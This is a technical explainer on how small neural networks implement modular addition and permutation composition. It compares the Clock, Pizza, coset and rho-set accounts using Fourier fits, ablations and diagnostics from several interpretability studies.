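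Attention of this form can multiply. Suppose a head would copy the vector v(a) from the first number and v(b) from the second. Its output is the average of the two vectors, weighted by attention, which works out as

(v(a) + v(b))/2 + (g(a) − g(b))(v(a) − v(b)).

Expanding the last product gives terms such as g(a)v(b), a wave in a times a wave in b. In the heads at frequencies 35 and 52, v consists mostly of waves at the head's own frequency, so the output includes the kind of product used in the identities. The two heads at frequency 42, however, have nearly the same v and nearly opposite g, so their products cancel and the sum of the two heads is just v(a) + v(b), which contains all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these two heads compensate by amplifying the signal.

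### What single neurons contain

The algorithm handles each frequency separately, and most neurons appear to do the same. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with a formula that uses a single frequency. The formula contains a constant, the four waves cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and the four products of a wave in a with a wave in b. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), the best such formula explained more than 85% of the variance. The weights leading out of these neurons match their frequencies. For example, 44 neurons have 14 as their best frequency, and the only sizable waves in their columns of L are the cosine and sine of frequency 14.

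One neuron written out in full shows how much else these formulas contain. Nanda and Lieberum approximate the first neuron with frequency 42, which explains over 90% of its variance. The product terms are

36(cos(wa)sin(wb) + sin(wa)cos(wb)) − 10cos(wa)cos(wb) + 38sin(wa)sin(wb),

which can be rewritten as

36sin(w(a + b)) − 24cos(w(a + b)) + 14cos(w(a − b)).

The algorithm needs the terms in a + b. The term in a − b does not help find the sum, and neither do the waves in a alone or b alone, which make up more than three quarters of the variation that the formula captures. A single neuron of this kind therefore computes the sum poorly. If the proposed algorithm is right, the unwanted terms must cancel when L combines many neurons.

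### The map from neurons to answers

L has 113 rows, so it could respond to as many as 113 independent patterns of neuron activity. The algorithm needs only ten, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Nanda and colleagues therefore approximated L by

L ≈ Σₖ (cos(wc) uₖ + sin(wc) vₖ),

where the sum runs over the five key frequencies and each uₖ and vₖ is a list of 512 weights, one per neuron. The difference between L and this approximation had less than 0.55% of the size of L. Size here means the square root of the summed squares, so in terms of squares the approximation misses only about 0.003%. L is, to a good approximation, a matrix of rank 10.

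This makes a sharp prediction possible. For the logits to come out right, the weighted sum of neurons given by uₖ should be proportional to cos(w(a + b)), and the one given by vₖ to sin(w(a + b)). At frequency 14, the two largest terms in the first sum are

44.6cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6sin(wa)sin(wb),

and the identity requires exactly this pattern, with equal coefficients and opposite signs. Across the ten sums, a single term in a + b explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

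The cosines are better evidence than the sines that the useless terms in the individual neurons cancel. In the sines, the two coefficients at each frequency agree almost perfectly (44.1 and 44.1 at frequency 14, for example), but they would in any network that treats a and b alike, whatever it computes. That symmetry doesn't force the cosine coefficients to match, and any difference between them leaves a term in a − b. The largest mismatch is 60.5 against 65.5, at frequency 52, and even there the leftover term has only 4% of the amplitude of the term in a + b.

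The network produces 113 logits for each of the 12,769 pairs, about 1.44 million in all. A weighted sum of the five functions cos(w(a + b − c)), with only the weights adjusted, explains 95% of their variance.

### Ablations in Fourier space

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depends on the parts that fit by replacing or removing pieces of the computation and measuring the loss again. For comparison, guessing gives a loss of about 4.73.

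| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their one-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the neurons' terms in a + b at the key frequencies | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions uₖ and vₖ in the activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep all the others | 5.27 |
| Keep only the 40 Fourier components of the logits at the key frequencies | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
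| Replace the logits with the fitted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Ablating the ten directions made the network do worse than guessing, even though 502 others remained. Ablating those 502 and keeping only the ten made it do better than the original network. The ten directions are therefore both necessary and sufficient for the low loss. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any one of the other 51 did no harm.

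Removing the components outside the key frequencies improves the network because they act like noise in its logits, and this noise raises the average loss. When the network is confident, its loss on a question is roughly e^(−g), where g is the gap between the correct logit and the best wrong one. Suppose the gap is 16 on two questions, with a loss of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ on each. If noise raises one gap to 17 and lowers the other to 15, the average gap stays the same, but the average loss rises by 54%, because the second loss rises by more than the first falls. If these components typically shifted the gaps by about 1.5, removing them would cut the loss by about 70%, which is the drop that Nanda and colleagues observed when they kept 40 Fourier components. Much of this noise is probably left over from an earlier stage of training, when the network had memorized its training data.

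By the same reasoning, even a 70% change in loss did not put accuracy at risk, because every loss in the table except 5.27 is tiny. At an average loss of 7.24 × 10⁻⁸, the losses on all 12,769 pairs would add up to less than 0.001, so the reduced network must give the correct answer a probability above 99.9% on every pair that the average covers.

The neuron ablations leave some doubt about where the noise comes from. Replacing 433 neurons with one-frequency formulas removed all their other frequencies, yet raised the loss by 3%. The stricter ablation, which keeps only the terms in a + b, lowered the loss by 77%. The noise must then come either from the waves in a alone, b alone and a − b, which may not cancel completely, or from the 79 neurons that the first ablation left unchanged.

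### Other training runs

The result from a single network could be a fluke, so Nanda and colleagues trained four more with different random starting weights. Each had three or four key frequencies, which differed from network to network. Removing these frequencies from the logits raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else lowered it, as in the main network, from about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

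They also varied the amount of training data, the modulus and the number of layers, and concluded that every network which generalized under weight decay used some version of the algorithm. The evidence for this is uneven. With moduli of 53 and 109, the sum of cosines explained between 88% and 99% of the variance in the logits. In one network trained on 80% of the pairs, which had only two key frequencies (38 and 41), the sum explained just 64%, even though the test loss was only 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. When they replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, the sum explained between 71% and 89%, and the embeddings were not sparse in the Fourier basis.

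### How the neurons form the products

The 2023 study shows that the products are present in the neurons' activations, but explains little about how the neurons compute them. Nanda and Lieberum call the details "highly convoluted". Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, object that the analysis describes the waves going into and coming out of the neurons, but treats the step between them as a black box.

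The attention heads can form some products, as shown above. Zeroing all the heads raised the loss to 24.3, but this doesn't show whether those products matter, because the heads also carry all the information about a and b to the equals sign.

ReLU can form products too, which Nanda and Lieberum found surprising. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* gives the approximation

ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.70cos(wa) + 0.70cos(wb) + 0.43cos(wa)cos(wb).

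The input contains no product and the output does. Later work on simpler networks explains how many such neurons can combine into a clean result. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention to add modulo 23. Each neuron m received a signal proportional to

z = cos(wa + φₘ) + cos(wb + φₘ),

where the phase φₘ differed from neuron to neuron. The neuron's weight for the answer c was proportional to cos(wc + 2φₘ), with exactly twice the phase.

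ReLU(z) equals (z + |z|)/2. The linear part z/2 cannot multiply anything, so |z| has to do the work. The algebra is easier with z², which is also the same for z and −z. Squaring z gives a cross term,

2cos(wa + φₘ)cos(wb + φₘ) = cos(w(a + b) + 2φₘ) + cos(w(a − b)),

and multiplying this by the output weight gives

½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φₘ) + cos(w(a − b))cos(wc + 2φₘ).

The phase has dropped out of the first term, so this term is the same in every neuron and adds up across the network. The other two terms still contain the phase, so their positive and negative values cancel when the phases are spread evenly around the circle. The squares of the two cosines in z also produce false peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b, but these are half as high as the peak at the correct answer.

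He and colleagues tested the role of |z| by replacing ReLU with other activation functions after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |z| or z², but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing among 23 answers, with z or z³, which change sign when z does. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that with ReLU itself, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows, if the phases are random and each output phase is the sum of the two input phases.

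This account applies less certainly to the 2023 network, which uses both attention and ReLU. Yip and colleagues fixed every attention weight at one half, which prevents the heads from multiplying. Their transformers still learned to add modulo 59, with doubled output phases like those that He and colleagues found, so attention is not needed for the products. In transformers that learn their attention weights, McCracken and colleagues found that the inputs to most first-layer neurons are still plain sums of a wave in a and a wave in b. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that a few neurons also receive a wave in a + b, and describes attention as a weak nonlinearity. These results suggest that ReLU does most of the multiplying. They also allow other interpretations of the algorithm, since a network that averages the two points before the neurons need not follow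 the identities step by step. Researchers later disputed how many networks use the Clock.

### The unexplained variance

The formulas don't account for 5% of the variance in the logits, between 1.8% and 6.8% in the ten sums of neurons, and up to 15% in each of the 433 well-fitted neurons. Most of the other 79 neurons have no good description. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* mentions a cluster of neurons with no particular frequency that are active on every input. ReLU leaves their values unchanged, so they only pass on a linear signal, and the post doesn't explain what they contribute to the network.

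Nanda and Lieberum regard the remainder as noise, and the ablations support this, because the network did better without it. But a small remainder is not always noise. Yip and colleagues found that about 84% of neurons in the transformers with fixed attention carried a weak second wave at twice their main frequency. The second wave raises the correct answer's score on pairs where the main wave barely separates that answer from the others. A formula with only the main frequencies would have counted this wave as unexplained variance.

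## Telling rival algorithms for the same task apart

A network that adds numbers usually places them on circles, one for each key frequency. The circles alone do not show how the network gets from two points to the point for their sum. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, using 80% of the 3,481 pairs. They compared two networks that differed only in their attention: one computed its attention weights in the ordinary way, while the other gave the two numbers the same fixed weight on every input. Both learned circles and reached perfect accuracy, but their logits followed different patterns. The ordinary network seemed to use the Clock, a procedure that adds angles. The researchers called the other network's procedure the Pizza.

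### The Pizza algorithm

The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two embedded numbers. At frequency k, with w = 2πk/p, the midpoint has the coordinates (cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 and (sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2. Standard identities turn these into

x = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2) and y = cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2).

All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the center of the circle. The p possible sums give p lines, and the region closest to each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

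The line for a given sum has the angle w(a + b)/2, which is half the angle the answer needs, and the midpoint may be on either side of the center. The network has to double the angle and ignore the side. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| stays within 0.17 of cos 2t for every angle t. This gives

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b)),

and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives |cos(w(a − b)/2)| sin(w(a + b)). A final linear step multiplies these two numbers by cos(wc) and sin(wc) and adds the results, so the score for the answer c is

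|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

ReLU can compute the absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). No step has to multiply a function of a by a function of b.

The Clock's score is cos(w(a + b − c)) alone. The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, which is zero when a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Their sums are 8 and 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the center, so nothing computed from the midpoint can distinguish the two sums. Zhong and colleagues prove that the problem is more general, because any sum of waves at one frequency contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) if it treats a and b alike.

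When the modulus is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other on a circle, but some are nearly so. With p = 59 and k = 17, two numbers that differ by 26 give a factor of 0.027, so all 59 scores are close to zero and a little noise can change which is highest. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network's embedding to a single circle, it answered only 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The full network had two other main circles, at frequencies 3 and 44, where the factors for a difference of 26 are 0.53 and 0.34.

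Each main circle also had a partner at twice its frequency. Numbers that are nearly opposite at frequency k are close together at 2k, where their midpoint has the angle w(a + b). The partner contributes −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)), which favors the correct answer most on the pairs where the main circle fails. This term works against the correct answer when a and b are close, but the main circle is strongest for those pairs. By the end of training, removing the partners lowered accuracy only to 99.7%.

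### Two diagnostics

Zhong and colleagues turned the differences between the algorithms into two numbers that a program can compute for any trained network.

Gradient symmetricity compares how the two embeddings affect the logits. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding lists how fast the logit changes as each coordinate of the embedding changes. For a triple (a, b, c), let gₐ and g_b be the gradients of the logit for c with respect to the embeddings of a and b. The diagnostic is the average, over 100 random triples, of

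gₐ · g_b / (|gₐ| |g_b|),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A network that begins by adding the embeddings must score 100%, because a small change to either one has the same effect on their sum. In the Clock formula, the gradients at a given frequency are at an angle of w(a − b) to each other, so the cosines average out to zero.

Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of the correct answers, one for each pair (a, b). It is

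(average standard deviation among pairs with the same a − b) / (standard deviation among all pairs).

The result is near 0 when the difference a − b determines the logit, as in the Pizza, and near 1 when the difference doesn't affect it. An exact Clock would give every correct answer the same logit, making the ratio 0/0, so for a network close to a Clock the diagnostic reflects only the pattern of the leftover noise.

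| | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues treat a distance irrelevance below 0.4 as typical of the Pizza, and a gradient symmetricity close to 100% as a reason to rule out the Clock. The ordinary network clearly does not just add its embeddings, but its gradient symmetricity of 33% is also some way above the 0% that an ideal Clock would have.

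A more direct test compares the formulas with the logits. After reducing the fixed-attention network to one circle, Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula explained just over 99% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. The two formulas share a factor, so the 75% is not evidence that the network partly uses the Clock algorithm. Even if the logits followed the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula could explain up to 81% of their variance. This limit is the squared average of |cos|, (2/π)², divided by the average of cos², 1/2.

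They also varied the strength of attention in small steps between fixed and ordinary. The learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to make the change. But the design did not fully determine which algorithm a network learned. After several tries, a network of width 1,024 with ordinary attention learned Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156. In another run with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

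### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues dispute that these are different algorithms. Their argument starts from how a single neuron responds to its input. If the input is a wave of frequency 11 and the modulus is 66, the wave repeats every 6 numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60. These 11 numbers form a coset, and the neuron responds to them all equally. With a modulus of 67, which is prime, the wave never repeats exactly, but moving 6 numbers along changes its angle by only 1/67 of a turn. A cosine that is 1 at 0 is 0.996 at 6, 0.98 at 12 and 0.96 at 18. McCracken and colleagues call a run of numbers reached by such steps an approximate coset.

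They then compare the whole network to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number below 91 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be in both 3, 10, 17, 24, ... and 10, 23, 36, 49, ..., and 10 is the only number below 91 that is. In the approximate version, the neurons at each frequency raise the logits of an approximate coset of answers, and the answer raised at every frequency gets the largest total. The earlier example of 100 + 20 works this way, since frequency 14 barely separated the answers 7 and 15 but frequency 35 ruled out 15. By their bound, about log n frequencies are enough for a modulus of n.

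The evidence comes from many networks. Most first-layer neurons in transformers receive plain sums of waves, and the same sums appeared in designs without attention. Replacing these inputs with fitted waves left accuracy at 100% over much of a wide grid of learning rates and weight decays. The two networks from *The Clock and the Pizza* also fit the pattern, and their neurons look almost the same once the numbers are reordered so that every wave has frequency 1.

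The evidence for real remainders is mixed. With a modulus of 66, networks showed some preference for frequencies that produce exact cosets. But in 100,000 networks trained with a modulus of 91, all frequencies appeared about equally often, as they did with the prime modulus 89.

An approximate coset can also have any length, so every neuron driven by a single wave responds on an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that all sinusoidal functions satisfy the theorem. The Clock and the Pizza both fit the scheme, because it describes how a network combines its frequencies, while they differ in what happens within one frequency. McCracken and colleagues accept this and compare their scheme to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures.

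Their reanalysis also explains some embeddings that had looked like a third kind of algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings. Others had embeddings that formed lines or looping curves when plotted along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. McCracken and colleagues point out that plotting a wave of frequency 35 against one of frequency 8 draws a looping curve, even if each wave belongs to an ordinary circle. This cannot be the full explanation, because the filter for circular embeddings checked each component separately and would have passed a network with one pure wave per component.

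### Discs and tori

*On the geometry and topology of representations* makes a stronger claim about what happens within one frequency. The paper examines preactivations, the inputs that neurons receive before ReLU, and takes all the neurons with the same frequency together. A group of m neurons turns each pair (a, b) into m numbers, so the p² pairs become p² points in m dimensions. Suppose that neuron i has the preactivation

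cos(wa + φᵢ) + cos(wb + ψᵢ).

If φᵢ and ψᵢ are equal in every neuron, this expands to

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) cos φᵢ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) sin φᵢ.

Every neuron then computes a mixture of the same two numbers, twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and the points fill a flat disc. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons need four numbers: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and another for b.

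The networks from 2023 were available to download, so the paper tested this on them. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in a group's preactivations. The network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a Clock had a disc, like the Pizza. A torus appeared in a different design, which has no attention and receives the two embeddings side by side instead of their sum. In that design, four components each explained about a quarter of the variance.

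To check that these were not isolated cases, the researchers trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. When a neuron's two phases are equal, this pair has a = b. The distributions for fixed and ordinary attention were nearly the same. The maximum mean discrepancy between them, a distance that is zero for identical distributions, was below 0.04. It was at least 0.17 between either of them and the side-by-side design. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

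### Which side of the ReLU

The theorem behind this conclusion provides little evidence by itself, because it assumes that every preactivation is a wave in a plus a wave in b. No such sum contains a wave in a + b, so the assumption already excludes the Clock. The conclusion therefore depends on the measurements, and the studies measured different things.

| Study | What it measured | Where in the network |
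|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Neuron activations, output weights, logits | After the ReLU |
| Zhong and colleagues | Gradients, logits of correct answers | From the embedding to the logits |
| McCracken and colleagues | Inputs to single neurons | Mainly before the first ReLU |
| *On the geometry and topology of representations* | Inputs to groups of neurons | Mainly before the first ReLU |

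Zhong and colleagues describe a Clock in which attention performs the multiplication. The neurons would then receive points on a circle, at the angle w(a + b). The disc, which comes from the network they used as their example, is strong evidence against this.

The results for addition modulo 113 are harder to dismiss. Nanda and colleagues found products in the neurons' activations, but they measured the activations after the ReLU, which can itself create products, so the finding is compatible with a disc.

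The logits of that network do show that it was not a pure Pizza. Halving the input to a ReLU halves its output, so neurons that received only the disc would pass the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| on to the logits. By the calculation above, the Clock formula could then explain at most 81% of the variance, but it explained 95%, so something must have compensated for the factor. Products formed in the attention heads, constant offsets in the neurons' inputs, or additional waves may have done so. Attention is plausible because a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks modulo 59 also received a wave in a + b. In one of the other networks that Nanda and colleagues trained, the Clock formula explained only 64% of the variance, so the same argument does not rule out a Pizza there.

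The two diagnostics are also better described as detecting whether the neurons' two phases are equal. The side-by-side design has low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, as a Clock does, although it has no attention that could multiply anything. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed the high distance irrelevance of such networks and left it for later work.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* recomputed both diagnostics, using all 59³ triples for gradient symmetricity instead of a sample of 100. Neither diagnostic always separated fixed from ordinary attention. The paper describes the two designs as very close, but its table lists the discrepancy between them in gradient symmetricity, 0.77, as a very strong difference. The discrepancy in distance irrelevance was 0.21. So networks of the two designs can differ in how their logits respond to the embeddings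 even when their first-layer inputs have the same shape.

### How a group of neurons votes

The shape of the preactivations leaves open how the neurons get from a disc to the right answer. He and colleagues, in their study of ReLU networks that add modulo 23, describe the process as a majority vote. If a neuron's output phase is twice its input phase φₘ, as in the previous section, and squaring again stands in for ReLU, its contribution to the logit for c is proportional to

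cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φₘ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φₘ)].

The first term in the brackets supports the correct answer, and the other two are noise. For the noise to cancel exactly, the neurons' phases must be balanced after doubling and also after quadrupling. Three equally strong neurons with phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees meet both conditions. Four at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees meet only the first, because quadrupling each of these angles gives a whole number of turns, so the last term adds up instead of canceling.

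The trained network used all 11 frequencies, and within each one the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle. To test how much this matters, He and colleagues set the weights of a 128-neuron network by formula. With all frequencies and evenly spread phases, the loss was 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Confining the phases to one fifth of the circle raised it to 4.82, worse than the 3.14 expected from guessing at random among 23 answers. With one frequency and evenly spread phases, the loss was 1.64.

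The vote does not remove the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2), which is the square of the Pizza's factor and the same in every neuron of a given frequency. Multiplying it by the correct vote gives

½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c)).

The last two waves produce the false peaks at 2a and 2b mentioned in the previous section, so these peaks have the same cause as the Pizza algorithm's difficulty with opposite points.

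This network adds the two embeddings before its first layer, which makes the input phases equal, so the account covers only the disc. A little algebra extends the account to the torus. If a neuron's input phases are φ and ψ and its output phase is φ + ψ, the false peak at 2a has phase φ − ψ. When this difference is spread evenly across neurons, the false peaks cancel along with the rest of the noise. This fits the finding that networks with a torus showed no dependence on a − b.

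### Comparing two networks

The dispute is partly about what "algorithm" means. Zhong and colleagues use the word for the computation within one frequency, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the entire network. McCracken and colleagues refer to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry it out. Two networks can match at one level and differ at another. For example, the Clock and the Pizza combine their frequencies in the same way, but only the Pizza does poorly on opposite points.

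A claim that two networks are the same should therefore specify the level, the layer and whether it applies before or after the ReLU. The claim should also be one that could be false. *On the geometry and topology of representations* suggests that all the networks compute the same map, from a torus of input pairs to a circle of sums. Any network that embeds numbers on circles and adds them correctly has to compute that map in some form, so this agreement shows little more than that the networks solve the same task. The finding that two designs both have discs in their first layer is more informative, because those layers could have had different shapes.

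It also helps to study neurons in groups. Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of one Pizza network without attention and found 44 neurons serving a single circle. One of them computes ReLU(0.53x − 1.14y + 0.25), where x and y are the coordinates of the summed embeddings, and its purpose isn't obvious from this formula. But when (x, y) lies at angle t on a circle of radius 1, a weighted sum of all 44 neurons is close to 8cos(2t + 2), a wave at the doubled angle that the Pizza algorithm needs. Fitting single neurons is still necessary to find out which ones belong together and to catch exceptions that a group's principal components can hide.

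## Testing an explanation with interventions and proofs

Permutation composition is a better test of interpretability methods than modular addition, because three teams trained the same architecture on it and gave three different explanations.

The network receives two permutations of five objects, x and y, and has to output xy, the result of applying y and then x. It has a separate embedding for each input and one layer of 128 neurons. The maps from the embeddings to the neurons are linear, so three lists of 120 numbers describe neuron i completely. It receives lᵢ(x) from one input and rᵢ(y) from the other, and it has a weight uᵢ(z) on each possible answer z. The logit for z is

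bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)).

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works with irreps, matrices that multiply in the same way as permutations combine. In their algorithm, which they named "group composition via representations", the embeddings turn x and y into matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), and the neurons multiply these to get ρ(xy). For each answer z, the output weights then compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹).

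The trace is largest when the matrix is the identity, as it is for the correct answer. For five cards, the "standard" irrep consists of 4 × 4 matrices, and the trace equals the number of cards that xy and z put in the same place, minus 1. The correct answer scores 4, an answer one swap away scores 2, and an answer with every card in the wrong place scores −1. In modular addition the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

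The network they studied most closely used the standard irrep and the sign irrep, which is +1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. These two accounted for almost all the variance in both embeddings. Each embedding could have had rank 120 but had rank 17, with one dimension for each of the 16 matrix entries and one for the sign. The standard irrep had 119 neurons and the sign irrep had 7, while 2 neurons were never active. A linear map recovered the entries of the standard ρ(xy) from the activations almost exactly. Ablating the directions for ρ(xy) raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 expected from guessing. Ablating the directions for ρ(x) and ρ(y) made no difference.

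The explanation is weakest in its claim that the network multiplies matrices. The network's last step is linear, so if the logits follow the traces, the entries of ρ(xy) must be available in the activations, however the neurons computed them. Finding the entries there is therefore not evidence of matrix multiplication. They also accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLU computes the product only for the sign irrep, where the matrices are single numbers.

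### Sorting permutations into cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues examined each neuron's input to the ReLU. For nearly every neuron, this input took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

The simplest case is a sign neuron. It receives +1 from x if x is even and −1 if x is odd, and the reverse from y. If x and y are both even or both odd, the two inputs cancel. If x is even and y is odd, they add up to 2 and the neuron fires. If x is odd and y is even, they add up to −2, which ReLU turns into zero. The neuron therefore fires only when xy is odd, but it misses half of those cases. A second neuron with the signs reversed has to cover them.

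A more typical neuron uses two subgroups: H₁, the permutations that leave card 1 in place 1, and H₅, those that leave card 5 in place 5. The cosets of H₅ sort the possible values of y by where they move card 5. The cosets of H₁ sort the possible values of x by which place they fill place 1 from. The neuron's inputs are:

| Place k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(y), if y moves card 5 to place k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
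| l(x), if x moves the card in place k to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If k is the same for both, card 5 ends up in place 1 and the inputs cancel. Otherwise card 5 ends up elsewhere and the sum is not zero. For example, if y moves card 5 to place 4 and x fills place 1 from place 2, the sum is 4 and the neuron fires. If the two places are swapped, the sum is −4 and the neuron does not fire. The neuron fires for 10 of the 25 combinations, and a neuron with reversed signs fires for another 10.

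The neuron fires only when card 5 is not in place 1, so its output weights are lower for the 24 answers that put that card there. The network has neurons like this for every combination of card and place. Any wrong answer misplaces at least one card, so some neurons count against it, while none count against the correct answer.

To find these neurons automatically, Stander and colleagues defined the coset concentration of a function f for a subgroup H:

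C_H(f) = (sum of the variances of f within each coset of H) / (variance of f over the whole group).

In the example, r(y) has a variance of 8 overall and none within any coset, so C is 0. A value below 1 suggests that the cosets help to describe the neuron. The formula adds the variances instead of averaging them, so for a function unrelated to H, C is roughly the number of cosets. A search has to leave out the subgroup that contains only the identity, because each of its cosets has a single element and every function is constant on it. The group of permutations of five objects has only 156 subgroups, so a program can try them all. In 228 networks trained on permutations of five or six objects, more than 99.2% of neurons had a value below 1 for some subgroup, and most of those values were below 10⁻⁶.

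Removing all neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks for five objects, and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

### Causal tests and a missing control

Stander and colleagues then changed the networks to test predictions of the coset account. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, later made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53. The table gives the average accuracy over 128 networks of each kind.

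| Change | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Interventions confirmed all the predictions for permutations. The two embeddings encode different kinds of coset, so swapping them should ruin the network's performance. Only the cancellation between them matters, so reversing both signs should do no harm, but reversing just one should also ruin performance. An absolute-value activation gives the combined output of a neuron and its mirror image, so it should reduce the loss, which fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. Noise that raises the neurons' inputs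 makes inactive neurons fire, so it should do more damage than noise that lowers them.

Networks trained on addition modulo 53 cannot be using cosets, because 53 is prime and the group has only trivial subgroups. Yet they responded to every intervention in the same way as the networks that Stander and colleagues studied. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have refuted it. The effect of replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which Stander and colleagues regarded as a strange property that matrix multiplication does not predict, has a general explanation. As in modular addition, the linear half of ReLU cancels when the network adds up its neurons, so the replacement roughly doubles the logits. This lowers the loss of any network that is nearly always right.

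The matrix multiplication account also doesn't explain why neurons take a few discrete values, and it doesn't distinguish between neurons with the same irrep. Conjugate subgroups often share an irrep, yet the output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with −0.2% for neurons whose subgroups were merely conjugate, such as H₁ and H₂.

The logits, by contrast, cannot distinguish the two accounts, because a network that counts the cosets shared by xy and z is counting the cards that both put in the same place, which is the trace plus 1.

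### Vectors that the permutations rearrange

Wu and colleagues found a structure that produces both patterns. The 2 × 2 matrices for three cards act on the plane and permute the three corners of an equilateral triangle. Similarly, the standard irrep for five cards permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues call any such set of vectors a ρ-set.

Each neuron uses two vectors from the set, b and b′, and a direction a:

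l(x) = b · ρ(x)a, r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′, u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′.

Here ρ(y)b′ is again one of the five vectors, which we can call q. We can rewrite the first formula as l(x) = a · p, where p = ρ(x⁻¹)b is also one of the five. The neuron therefore receives a · p − a · q, the difference between the positions of p and q along a. If the five vectors have the positions 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 along a, this is the neuron for H₁ and H₅.

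The inputs are weighted sums of the entries of one irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. They also depend only on where a permutation sends a single vector, so they are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. Neither property implies the other; for instance, a function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several irreps. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties has the form given here, so their description of a single input to a single neuron follows from the two older accounts combined. They add that all the neurons in a circuit share the same direction a and together cover every pair (b, b′), 25 in all.

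This is enough to explain why the network gets the right answer. If we scale the vectors to length 1, each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/4 with any other. A neuron fires only if p and q differ, and then its weight on the correct answer is +1/4. Its weight on any other answer is either +1/4 or −1. If the five vectors all have different positions along a, every wrong answer gets a weight of −1 from at least one active neuron, so the correct answer has the highest total.

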